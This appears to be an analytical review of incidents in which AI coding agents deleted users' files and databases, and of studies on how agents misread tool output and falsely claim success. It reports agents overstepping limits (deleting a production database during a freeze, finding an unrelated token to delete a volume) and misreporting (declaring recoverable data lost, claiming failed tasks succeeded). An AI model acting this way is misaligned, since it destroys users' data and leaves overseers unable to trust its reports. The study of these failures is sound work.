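This path starts at `C:\` and then goes up one level. A drive has no level above its root, so the path leads to `C:\anuraag_xyz project`. `mkdir` would create the folder there without an error, the move commands would put the files in it, and nothing would appear on the desktop. This is only a conjecture, though it explains the location better than a failed `mkdir` does.

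If either explanation is right, the failure was still silent, because the folder was not where the agent had specified and the output did not indicate this. The agent also wrongly concluded first that the files were in the new folder on the desktop, and later that they no longer existed. The second error was arguably more dangerous, because a user who believes his files are gone has little reason to keep looking, and may clean up or reinstall the system while they are still on the disk.

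### What the press and the databases recorded

Most news reports presented the overwriting theory as fact. WinBuzzer wrote that all the files except the last had been "permanently deleted". Ars Technica's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data*, gave the same mechanism without attribution and paired the case with one from the same month in which Replit's agent deleted a production database. Mashable instead attributed the claim that only one file had survived to Gupta's blog post. Google had not replied to Mashable's request for comment by the time of publication. The news site LatestLY called Gupta a software developer, which made his technical analysis look better founded than he had claimed.

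The press version then entered the incident databases. The AI Incident Database's entry describes permanent deletion and moves that "overwrote all but one file". It is based on a single report, the WinBuzzer article, and links to issue 4586, where Gupta posted a correction, but does not include the correction itself. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in a monitor that collects incidents from the news, has an AI-generated summary that refers to "irreversible data loss". The summary also combines the case with a separate security problem in Gemini CLI and mentions urgent patches from Google. A reader could easily conclude that Google had confirmed the deletion and fixed its cause.

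All these accounts go back to one user's post, so their number adds nothing to the evidence. Anyone who counts destructive incidents from such databases will find this case listed as a confirmed data loss with a known cause, although neither the loss nor its cause was established.

### The check that was missing

Gupta's diagnosis of a missing state check is more convincing than his theory of the cause. Whether `mkdir` failed or created the folder in the wrong place, the agent moved everything out of the project folder without first confirming that the new folder was on the desktop. It did read the old folder after the first move, but that could only show that the files had left, not whether they had arrived safely, gone to the wrong place or been destroyed.

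If `..` led to the wrong parent folder in every command, checking with `dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"` would have found the folder there, as the agent expected. The check would have needed the folder's full path on the desktop to reveal the problem before any file moved.

Gemini CLI typically asks for confirmation before sensitive operations, and Gupta may have approved these commands himself. That would have given him a chance to catch the mistake, but the commands looked harmless, and approving them would not have shown him where they would take effect. He found the problem only when he looked at his desktop, and by then the project folder was empty.

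It is unknown why the files ended up on the C drive or whether Google traced the fault. Anyone with a Windows computer and the July 2025 version of Gemini CLI could probably find out why the files ended up there by having the agent run the same two commands on a folder of copies, then looking for the new folder on the desktop first and in `C:\` second.

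## Other data losses and what the tools had told the agent

Gupta eventually found his files, but other users of AI agents had to restore theirs from backups or lost them for good. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, retells four of these losses in a blog post and calls them "the same story with different file paths". In each case, an agent ran a deletion with its user's full permissions. However, the agents had read quite different output beforehand, and often nothing suggests that any of it was false.

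Nine losses reported between July 2025 and September 2026 can be compared with the Gemini CLI case. The comparison covers what the last output before the damage contained, whether it was true, whether the agent checked the system before deleting anything, and whether it turned to a more forceful command after an error. False information clearly contributed to only one of the nine losses, and it came from an old file that the agent had unpacked. More often, the agent ran a deletion on the wrong location, and any output that could have revealed the mistake arrived after the files were gone.

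Most of these accounts come from the person affected or from someone retelling that person's post, and few include a log. Several quote the agent's explanation, which is weak evidence for the same reasons as in the Gemini CLI case.

### A state file that listed the wrong system

Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude Code destroyed a website's live network, services and database while Alexey Grigorev was using it to update the site. Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. The agent used a command from Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as servers and databases. Terraform keeps a state file, a list of the resources it manages. If a running database is missing from the list, Terraform behaves as if it didn't exist, but `terraform destroy` deletes any database that is listed.

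*Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with Grigorev, reports that he was working on a new laptop that lacked the state file. Without that file, Terraform normally tries to create everything from scratch, which would explain the duplicate resources that the agent then tried to remove. In his post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata), Grigorev writes that he did not notice the agent unpacking an archive of his Terraform files. The archive's older state file replaced the current one. He thought `terraform destroy` would remove only the new resources, so he let it run, and it removed the production system.

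This is the closest of the nine to the false-success route, because a cleanup that was reasonable for the duplicates was disastrous for what the file actually listed. But no command had failed silently. Terraform did exactly what the file called for, and Grigorev shared the agent's mistaken idea of what the file contained. There is also no sign of escalation.

Terraform normally lists every resource it is about to destroy and waits for confirmation, unless it is run with an option that turns this off. It is unknown whether the agent saw such a list. Rootly mentions that the agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so Grigorev may never have seen one. A list that included the course database would have been accurate, available in time, and probably enough to stop the deletion. Checking the cloud provider's console would also have worked, because the console doesn't depend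 on the state file. Grigorev opened it only after the site had gone down.

### Empty results and a credential error

Of the agents in these cases, Replit's most directly blamed a tool result. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds and hosts software. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. In Beatrice Nolan's report for Fortune, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. When Lemkin asked about the deletion, the agent admitted to "panicking" in response to empty queries.

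An empty result has at least three possible causes: the data is gone, the query ran against the wrong database, or the query selected the wrong records. None of these is a reason to delete anything. The published accounts don't establish which one occurred. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases as one of the fixes, so the agent may well have been able to confuse the two, but nobody has shown that this confusion produced the empty results.

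The word "panicking" explains little about the Replit incident because logs can't confirm a motive, though they could show whether the agent ran a destructive command right after a query returned nothing. If it did, the incident is a case of escalation after an ambiguous result. So far the main evidence for that sequence is the agent's own account.

After the damage, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he was able to recover the data. It had also written that it "destroyed months of work in seconds". Like Gemini CLI, the agent declared data lost when they were not.

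The sequence of events is much clearer in the PocketOS case. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies, and its founder, Crane, described the loss of its production database on 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By Crane's account, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems, and it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens also allowed their holders to delete volumes. A single request deleted the volume in nine seconds, and Railway did not ask for confirmation.

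Nothing in Crane's account suggests that the credential error was false. It may have been ambiguous, since a credential can fail because it has expired, belongs to another environment or contains a typo, but deleting stored data is a strange response to any of these problems. The agent also had to search for a token before it could delete the data, and it could have stopped to ask then. This is the clearest example of destructive escalation among the nine, although Crane mentions only one error rather than a series.

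When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. The second statement can be checked against the log, but the log may not show whether the agent was guessing. The command that Crane published is better evidence than either statement. It identifies the volume only by its ID, and nothing in it limits the deletion to staging.

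Accounts differ mainly on how much data PocketOS lost. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that the newest backup he could restore was three months old, because Railway kept its backups on the volume that the agent had deleted. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that the company recovered its data two days later. Both may be right, since Crane wrote before any such recovery. But Mallett's article is careless. It says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when Anthropic only supplied the model, and it reports a 30-hour outage, when Crane had described 30 hours without an answer from Railway.

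Crane puts much of the blame on Railway for deleting a volume without a confirmation step. Such a step could also have given the agent information it lacked. If Railway had refused the first request and named the production service that used the volume, the agent would have had a true and specific warning before the deletion, though it might still have gone ahead.

### Errors that arrived with the damage

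Claude Code user Mike Wolak filed issue 10077 in October 2025 after the agent ran `rm -rf` from the root of his Ubuntu system. Docker, whose account is second-hand, reports that the logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders and that all of the user's files were gone.

A single command could explain the thousands of refusals just as well as an agent that read them and carried on. When `rm -rf` reaches a file it doesn't have permission to delete, it prints an error and moves on to the next one. A harness usually returns the output after the command ends, so the agent probably read the first "Permission denied" after most or all of the damage was done. The messages were accurate, but they listed the files that had survived, not the ones that had been deleted. Docker's account doesn't include what the agent had read before it issued the command, so earlier output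 may still have misled it.

A Cursor user documented a similar loss on Windows much more fully. Aleksey_Nm (2026), in *[Windows] Agent Shell*, gives the exact command, the times and the agent's reading of the result. On 28 July 2026 the agent had finished converting some spreadsheets and wanted to delete one temporary folder. It ran this:

`cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""`

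The Command Prompt misread the backslashes in front of the inner quotation marks, and the deletion started at the root of drive D. Windows recorded about 210,000 deleted files in 41 seconds. Cursor's staff confirmed that this kind of quoting can make a deletion apply to the whole drive. Aleksey_Nm suspects that running the shell from inside the folder it was deleting also played a part, but nobody seems to have tested the two conditions separately.

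The agent got back exit code 32, a marker reading `TMP_STILL_EXISTS`, and error messages about files that Windows could not delete. It concluded that the cleanup had failed, which was true of the temporary folder. But the error messages named `\Program Files\cursor` and `\System Volume Information`, neither of which the command should have touched. With the `/q` option, `rmdir` prints nothing for the files it deletes, so the output listed the failures but not the 210,000 successful deletions.

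The agent therefore misread true output, but a single command had already emptied the drive, so the misreading did not cause the loss. The marker probably came from a check on whether the folder still existed, which can't detect damage anywhere else. The agent apparently didn't escalate either, since according to Aleksey_Nm its run ended about three seconds after the command finished. A longer run could have been worse, because an agent that believes only that a temporary folder wasn't deleted may well try again with a more forceful command.

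*Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows* describes an earlier case of the same fault. The agent tried to delete one folder of an image-generation program and instead deleted games and other files from drive D. A Cursor employee called the scenario familiar and later agreed that a user who reviews such a command can't easily see where the path will lead. These cases make the similar conjecture about Gupta's files more plausible, because a misplaced backslash that makes `rmdir` act on the root of a drive could do the same with `mkdir` and `move`. However, Gemini CLI is a different harness and may pass its commands on differently.

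The Mythic Society, an institution in Bengaluru, lost part of its archive of inscriptions and coins on 19 July 2026 to a command that discarded its own error messages. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post that cites issue 82165, reproduces the command. Claude Code wrote it to clear a program's cache folders. The command was supposed to insert each folder's name in place of `$1`, but Claude Code put the inner command in double quotes, so the outer shell filled in `$1` first. `$1` was empty there, so the path became `/*`, which matches everything at the top of the file system. The agent was working in Linux on a Windows machine with the Windows drives attached, so the deletion reached those too.

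The command hid its errors with `2>/dev/null`. It ran as `www-data`, a web server account that normally can't delete system files, so without the redirect it would probably have produced many "Permission denied" errors, as in Wolak's case. Here the errors might have helped, because the deletion ran in the background for about four minutes, and an agent that checked the output after ten seconds could have noticed that the command was working on the wrong folders. The quoting mistake caused the loss, but hiding the errors may have made it larger.

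According to The CyberSec Guru, the agent eventually noticed that files were disappearing and tried to stop the deletion, but a safety classifier twice blocked it from doing so. The user then shut down the Linux system by hand. The post's title refers to five years of data, but its text puts the loss at about 15% of the archive.

### Deletions aimed at the wrong place

Several other losses followed from a mistake about what a name, variable or folder referred to, with no sign that a tool had given a false result.

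In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the production database of a personal website. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares versions of a database's structure. Prisma can make the comparison using a shadow database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the production database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure from an out-of-date folder, which left two of the tables missing.

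Prisma worked as designed, and the account contains no misleading output. The command's name may have contributed to the mistake, since "diff" sounds like a command that only reads. It is unknown whether the agent checked the address, but it had filled in the incorrect option itself. It then stopped, looked into the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. This confession seems to have been about right, unlike those of the Gemini CLI and Replit agents. Backups and other copies restored much of the content.

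In August 2026, an agent deleted a 700 GB home directory while testing a deletion script. Sebastien Guillemot had asked Claude Fable for a way to clear out the temporary files that his agents kept leaving in `/tmp`. During a review of the design, Anthropic's safety system switched the session to older models, ending with Opus 4.8. According to Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, Opus 4.8 wrote a "safe" script meant to delete only what was in `/tmp`, because a link there might lead a deletion to files elsewhere. It tested the script by telling it to delete his home directory. The protection failed, and the script deleted the directory.

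Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the failure to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same variable name for different things. Neither account mentions false output. The agent ran a check that was harmless only if the script already worked. A folder of worthless files outside `/tmp` would have tested the protection equally well. `/tmp`, which held the files Guillemot had wanted to delete, survived, and he called this ironic. Many of his files also existed on GitHub, and he used another agent to piece together others from fragments on the disk.

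OpenAI found a related mistake in its own agent. Willison (2026), a blog by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. Most often, users had given the model full access without a sandbox, and it had tried to point `HOME`, the variable that holds the path of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real one by mistake. Sottiaux doesn't describe the individual steps or mention misleading output. The agent may have changed `HOME` in one command and deleted `$HOME` in the next, in a harness that loses such changes between commands, as Gemini CLI does with `cd`. It would then have acted on a false belief about state.

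The plainest errors involve the character `~`, which the shell replaces with the path of the home directory. In December 2025 Claude Code ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` and deleted most of a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes the diagnosis Claude later made from the log, which readers can trust because the mistake is visible in the command itself. In issue 12637, which Docker dates to November 2025, the agent had accidentally created a folder named `~`. It then tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, which deleted the home directory instead. A listing that showed a folder called `~` would have been accurate, but the agent needed to put the name in quotation marks when it ran the command.

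Another loss occurred in August 2026, when an agent deleted a user's personal folder while trying to clean up its own mistake. According to KOCPC, the user asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup, and the agent put it in the wrong directory and then ran `rm -rf /c/Users/harih/`. Its explanation was "Sorry, typo." dev.ua's *Sorry, typo* reports that the agent had confused the home folder with the temporary backup. This is not destructive escalation in the usual sense, because the agent was responding to its own mistake rather than to an error message, but the pattern is similar in that an attempt to repair a minor fault did far more damage than the fault itself.

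### Two cases in which a listing might have misled the agent

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, but TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered it. A Windows junction is a folder entry that points to a folder elsewhere. The agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions to the live files, and it treated them as ordinary folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which summarises TechRadar's article. The deletion followed the junctions into the project and also ruined its Git repository, which stored the files' history.

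Whether a tool misled the agent depends on how the agent looked at the folders. The `dir` command at the Command Prompt marks junctions, while a listing of names alone makes them look like any other folder. If the agent saw only names, it had a partial result and its mistake was understandable. If it saw the mark, it ignored true information. If it never listed the folders, it had no information. The surviving accounts don't show which of these happened, so the case should not count as evidence for or against misleading output.

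It is similarly unclear what the tools told the agent in the investor Nick Davidov's case. He asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted 15 years of family photos. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes the agent's statement that its script had deleted what it "thought was a separate empty folder" but was really the existing `photos` folder. A silent failure could produce that belief. Macs by default treat `Photos` and `photos` as the same name, and `mkdir -p Photos` returns 0 with no error if the folder already exists, so a script could treat the old folder as a new, empty one. Nobody has reported that this happened, and the agent's statement doesn't prove that it believed this about the folder. Listing the folder's contents before the deletion would have revealed the photos either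 way. Davidov later restored them from iCloud.

### False beliefs that came from the setup

Agents can also be misled by their instructions. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which the instructions wrongly described its models' environment as simulated. The models came across evidence that the systems were real but discounted it.

In Anthropic's tests, the tools supplied true information and the models' mistake persisted anyway. The Cursor agent likewise read the names of folders it should never have touched and still concluded that a small cleanup had failed. Its mistake came too late to affect the outcome, whereas the models in the tests went on acting. If an agent gives more weight to its existing assumptions than to what it has just read, more accurate output may not be enough to correct it. But false instructions about the whole environment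 influence an agent much more than one misleading exit code, so the tests don't indicate how often an agent would ignore a true result in ordinary work.

### The nine cases compared

The table starts with the case in which false information clearly played a part, followed by those in which the agent got an odd result or an error before the damage. "Unknown" means that the published accounts don't include the information or contradict each other.

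| Case | Output closest to the damage | Was it true? | Did the agent check first? | Did it escalate after an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club, reported March 2026 | Before: an old state file that listed the production system | Not for the planned cleanup | Unknown | No sign of it |
| Replit, July 2025 | Before: empty query results, according to the agent | Unknown | Unknown | Possibly |
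| PocketOS, April 2026 | Before: a credential mismatch | Apparently | No, according to the agent | Yes |
| Issue 10077, October 2025 | During: thousands of "Permission denied" messages | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cursor on Windows, July 2026 | After: exit code 32 and errors naming the wrong folders | Yes, but incomplete | Unknown | No |
| Mythic Society, July 2026 | During: no errors, because the command discarded them | No output to judge | Unknown | No sign of it |
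| Production database used as a shadow database, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of it |
| 700 GB home directory, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, with a test that caused the loss | No sign of it |
| Windows junctions, September 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

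## What larger sets of incident reports and recorded runs show

Nine cases can show that silent failures and misleading tool output lead to data loss, but not how often. Several research teams have gathered hundreds of incidents, but they sorted them by what the agent did, and none of their schemes has a category for misleading tool output. Recorded runs are more informative because they preserve what the agent read, but most of the failures in them are unfinished tasks rather than deleted files.

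### Two collections of incidents

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) draws on 16,586 issues that users filed on the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and coding tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. The first author and two annotators read these and confirmed 547, discarding setup errors, feature requests and bugs that did no operational harm. They labeled each issue with one or more of 33 types of failure. In two trial rounds, the annotators' labels agreed almost perfectly with the first author's.

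Of the 547 issues, 134 (24.5%) involved a destructive operation, meaning an irreversible command that deletes data, code or system files without authorisation. In a separate count of consequences, 170 issues (31.1%) involved data loss. The destructive category includes commands such as `rm -rf` but also covers gradual losses, such as when an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour session.

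The labels closest in name to misleading output are "deception" (86 issues), "fabrication" (53) and "false assurance" (50), but all three concern what the agent told its user. Al Hasan and Biswas also coded contributing factors. One of these, "Tool & API Misconfiguration", covers agents that set up a tool wrongly because their knowledge was outdated, but not tools that return wrong results. If an agent deleted files because a failed copy looked successful, the coders would probably have called it a destructive operation caused by "agentic hallucination", a factor that covers false beliefs about the state of a system and that they found in 136 issues. In one of those issues, the agent had relied on an eight-day-old notes file and proposed deleting working code. The notes file resembles the outdated state file in the DataTalks.Club case, but the "agentic hallucination" label attributes the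 error to the model.

Al Hasan and Biswas have no label for destructive escalation either. They describe agents deleting or overwriting working files during attempted repairs as a recurring pattern, but they don't count the cases. Their label for agents stuck in a cycle of failed tool calls applies to only two issues, and it covers repetition, not a move to more forceful commands.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on more kinds of source. For the September 2026 version, the team searched incident databases, security advisories, company disclosures, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged duplicates. Each record needs a source that the team could open and a verbatim quotation that establishes the event. One curator assigned the labels, and a second person checked them all but could see the curator's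 choices, so there is no measure of independent agreement.

More than half of these records are weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated. Only 92 are safety failures without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. These failures include destructive shell commands, but Kumar and colleagues don't say what share they make up. A silent failure would probably fall under "no-adversary autonomous action", along with every other mistake an agent made unprompted. Such cases would be hard to pick out afterwards because the field for the agent's tool access is "unknown" in all 487 records.

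### Why these counts are not rates

Incident collections probably overrepresent destructive cases and underrepresent silent failures, because users report problems that they notice and that harm them. A user whose home directory disappears is likely to file an issue, but one whose agent misread an empty result and recovered a minute later has little reason to, and one with an empty backup file may not know about it yet.

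This can greatly distort the shares. For example, if users reported 10% of the safety failures that destroy something and 1% of those that don't, a collection in which 24.5% of cases are destructive would come from a population in which about 3% are.

Nobody knows how many sessions the reports came from, so even a corrected share would not give the risk per session. The 134 destructive issues would be alarming if they came from ten thousand sessions but negligible if they came from a billion. Without session counts, it is also hard to compare the risks of different tasks. Bug fixing and setup account for over 65% of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed, perhaps because these tasks require agents to change files or because people use agents for them so often.

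The results also depend on which websites the records come from. In the registry, 336 records concern a generative AI system that took an action itself, and 24% of those involved real harm. When Kumar and colleagues left out the ten websites that had supplied the most records, the figure rose to 40%. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which could affect what they collected and how they labelled it.

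No single incident database is close to complete. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title across two public repositories. One had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. They then analysed 695 incidents from the two repositories. In a sample of 280 records that their search had left out, 23 belonged in the analysis, which suggests that they missed around 230 in total. They also note that reports rarely document whether the agent needed approval or ran in the background.

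### Replays of known incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system meant to avoid these problems by rebuilding reported incidents offline with made-up data and running current models in them. Each replay normally has a control version without the reported cause. For the Replit deletion, that cause is a test suite connected to the production database, and the control uses a temporary database instead. A program then checks the files or tables for harm, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's account.

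The team checked 253 reports against the most detailed sources it could find. It corrected 76, usually because of a wrong number, date or model name, and found two that their sources contradicted. One was a headline claiming that an agent had deleted a Swedish television season, which the broadcaster's own investigation attributed to human error. The team rebuilt 96 of the 199 incidents that met its criteria, in 108 versions. Only the 48 versions without an attacker resemble the losses discussed so far.

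Five models each ran every version three times: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6, luna and sol. Depending on the model, the harm recurred in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard, against at most 1% of control sessions. Without an attacker, the range was 20% to 31%. The paper's 89% figure is the share of replays in which harm occurred at least once with any model. It includes 39 replays in which the five models did not reproduce the harm in the main runs, and it occurred only with older or weaker models or after the replay was changed. The recurrence rates are a better guide to how current agents behave, although they also depend on which incidents the team chose to rebuild.

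In the Replit replay, the models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna never did so in 60 repeat sessions, and when the team ran GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the commercial products Codex CLI and Claude Code, both asked for permission first. The replay supports the explanation that the Replit agent confused development and production data. It doesn't test the agent's own account of empty query results, because it contains no such results.

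The replay of `terraform destroy` with an old state file is based on the DataTalks.Club case, the only one of the nine losses in which false information clearly played a part. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran it a combined 12 times and did no harm. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a substantial risk, and the replay may lack whatever made the command look safe in the original session.

The replay that best fits the false-success route recreates an incident from a bug report about Claude Cowork. A user's documents were in iCloud, which had moved their contents off the computer and left empty placeholders behind. The agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and deleted the originals. The copy command succeeds even when a file is an empty placeholder, so its success doesn't show that the contents are safe. In the replay, the placeholders also pass the user's own check, because their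 checksum (a short code computed to compare files) is right. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 destroyed the files in all six sessions in the commercial products, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 28 of 30 repeat sessions. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not make the mistake.

#### What the agents had read before the harm

Wang and colleagues varied the tool output only by adding notes to it. For each model, they took 7 to 11 replays in which it had usually done harm and attached a note to each tool result. With a neutral note, the models still did harm in 83% to 98% of sessions. A note that gave the relevant fact but not its consequence reduced this to between 58% and 82%. When the note also gave the consequence, for example that the tests would drop the production database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, and no other model did harm in more than 62%.

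These notes all added true or irrelevant information. The team did not make a failed command look successful, or compare a clear error with an ambiguous one. The experiment therefore shows that better information can prevent damage, but not how much damage false information causes.

In a separate analysis, GPT-5.6-sol read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them (39%), the agent had already read a tool result that showed the hazard, such as a listing of zero-byte placeholders. In the other 100, nothing it had read showed the hazard. In all 164 sessions, the agent acted without first mentioning the hazard as a risk. Missing and disregarded information therefore both seem common in these replays. But information can be missing even when every tool output is accurate. For example, an agent that never opens a configuration file doesn't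 learn that the database is live.

Escalation is the main cause of only 2 of the 199 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, and in replays of these two, harm occurred in just one of about 30 sessions. The count is low partly because each incident is labelled with the cause closest to the agent's decision. The DataTalks.Club loss is therefore labelled "wrong target", and the statistics don't include the old state file. An agent that deleted the wrong database after a series of errors could get the same label.

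Replays can't recover what the original report left out. Twelve incidents never recurred in replay, and seven of those involved destructive commands or cloud systems. According to Wang and colleagues, the reports of these incidents describe the harmful command but little of what came before it, including the tool output. Those missing details are needed to tell which of the two routes an incident took.

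### How long a wrong belief can last

Recorded runs of benchmark tasks largely avoid the reporting problem, because researchers can examine them whether or not anybody complained. Zhao and colleagues drew the 1,184 failed runs mentioned earlier from 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with automatic tests, using seven models from 2025 and three harnesses. They also kept 610 successful runs for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the failed runs, and two people then read each run and settled the labels.

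The annotators marked three points in runs with a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error, the mistake that in hindsight determined the outcome, came at a median of step 7. The step after which the run never recovered, which Zhao and colleagues call lock-in, came at a median of about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure came at a median of about step 16.

The delay of about ten steps between error and evidence is the difference between two medians, so it doesn't exactly describe a typical run. It also leaves out the runs in which no sign of the error ever appeared. Similarly, the medians for error and lock-in are five steps apart, but the median gap within a single run was only one step. About 39% of the runs had no gap, while 239 stayed recoverable for more than ten steps after the error.

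In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. It was working in a folder called `/app` and began by looking for the repository:

`REPO_DIR=$(dirname "$(find . -name .git | head -1)"); cd "$REPO_DIR"`

This searches for the hidden `.git` folder that every ordinary repository contains, works out which folder it is in, and goes there.

| Step | What the agent did | What it saw | Actual state |
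|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Ran the search and the `cd` | Nothing | Still in `/app`, outside the repository |
| 6 | Asked Git for the current branch and created a new one | Nothing | Still outside the repository, with no branch created |
| 7–22 | Wrote the pages of the website | No errors | Every page went into the wrong folder |
| 23 | Ran `git add -A` to record the pages | "fatal: not a git repository" | A finished website in the wrong place |

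The agent mistook the empty result at step 2 for success. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, when the agent committed to the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, which was 21 steps after the mistake and 17 after lock-in.

The `cd` may technically have succeeded. If the search found nothing, `dirname` would have turned the empty result into a single dot, the symbol for the current folder, and `cd .` would have run without error and without changing folders. The exit code would have been 0, and only a state check such as `pwd`, which prints the working directory, would have revealed the problem.

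Step 6 is harder to explain because, outside a repository, both of the agent's Git commands normally print the error that appeared at step 23. The published example may omit that output, or the output may never have reached the agent, whose harness worked through a terminal window. If the agent did receive the error at step 6, the failure was silent for only four steps, and the agent then missed a warning.

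The run destroyed nothing, and the agent could have moved the pages once it knew where they were. But a delete command with a relative path would have run on the wrong folder, as in the earlier `cd` examples.

### Misleading output or misread output

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause. The largest category, at 30.7%, was false premises, in which the agent acted on an assumption it had not checked. In another 4.4%, the agent misread the output, and in 4.1% it carried on despite evidence against its assumption. They had no separate category for misleading output. Errors caused by silent failures could be counted as false premises, but so could many errors made when the output was accurate.

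Their main example of a false premise is in fact a case of accurate output. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder and a user group, and ran this command:

`mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`

The reply was "sudo: not found", meaning that `sudo`, which runs commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission to create `/srv/shared` and built the folder elsewhere. But with `&&`, the shell tried to run `sudo` only because `mkdir` had succeeded, so the agent could have worked out from the command and the error message that the folder already existed.

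Whether agents respond to error signals seems to matter more than whether the signals appear. Signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This doesn't prove that responding caused the success, since harder tasks may produce errors that are harder to act on. But it is evidence against the idea that most failures happen because the tools hide the problem.

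An outside observer also struggles to spot a failure in time. For example, a run that starts in the wrong folder can look orderly to someone who doesn't know which folder is right. Zhao and colleagues gave another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first part of a run and asked whether it had already passed the point of no return, or "locked in". The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It rarely gave a warning before lock-in.

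### When the agent makes the false report

The highest failure rates in this literature are for false claims that a task is complete. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, June 2026) measured these claims on two benchmarks where a program can compare what the agent claims with the final state of a database.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight model families, of which 1,730 failed. He sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot". The agent falsely claimed success in 616 failures (36%) and admitted failure or handed over to a person in 753. The rest were unclear. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5%.

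The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps for shopping, payments and music. The agent ends each run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so Advani didn't have to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with such a status, the agent wrote "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%.

That figure excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status, so it isn't the share of all AppWorld runs, or even of all failures, that ended in a false claim. Advani also left out two of the four agent designs because they always write "success" when they finish, so their status is uninformative. The models were also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder).

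| Benchmark | Lowest rate of false claims among the failures counted | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | 13% (GPT-5.2) | 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) |
| AppWorld | 67% (LLaMA-3) | 89% (DeepSeekCoder) |

The often-quoted range of 13% to 89% combines these two rows, which differ in models, tasks and ways of counting. The spread within tau2-bench is more meaningful because those eight model families faced the same kinds of tasks. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length, had the highest rate there. Advani read its reasoning and found that it tended to argue that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

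In the telecoms tasks, only 3% of failures came with a false claim, compared with nearly half in the other two settings. The simulated telecoms customer can check the system's state independently, which may discourage or correct false claims. But there were only 15 such cases, and the telecoms tasks differ in other ways, so Advani treats this as a hypothesis.

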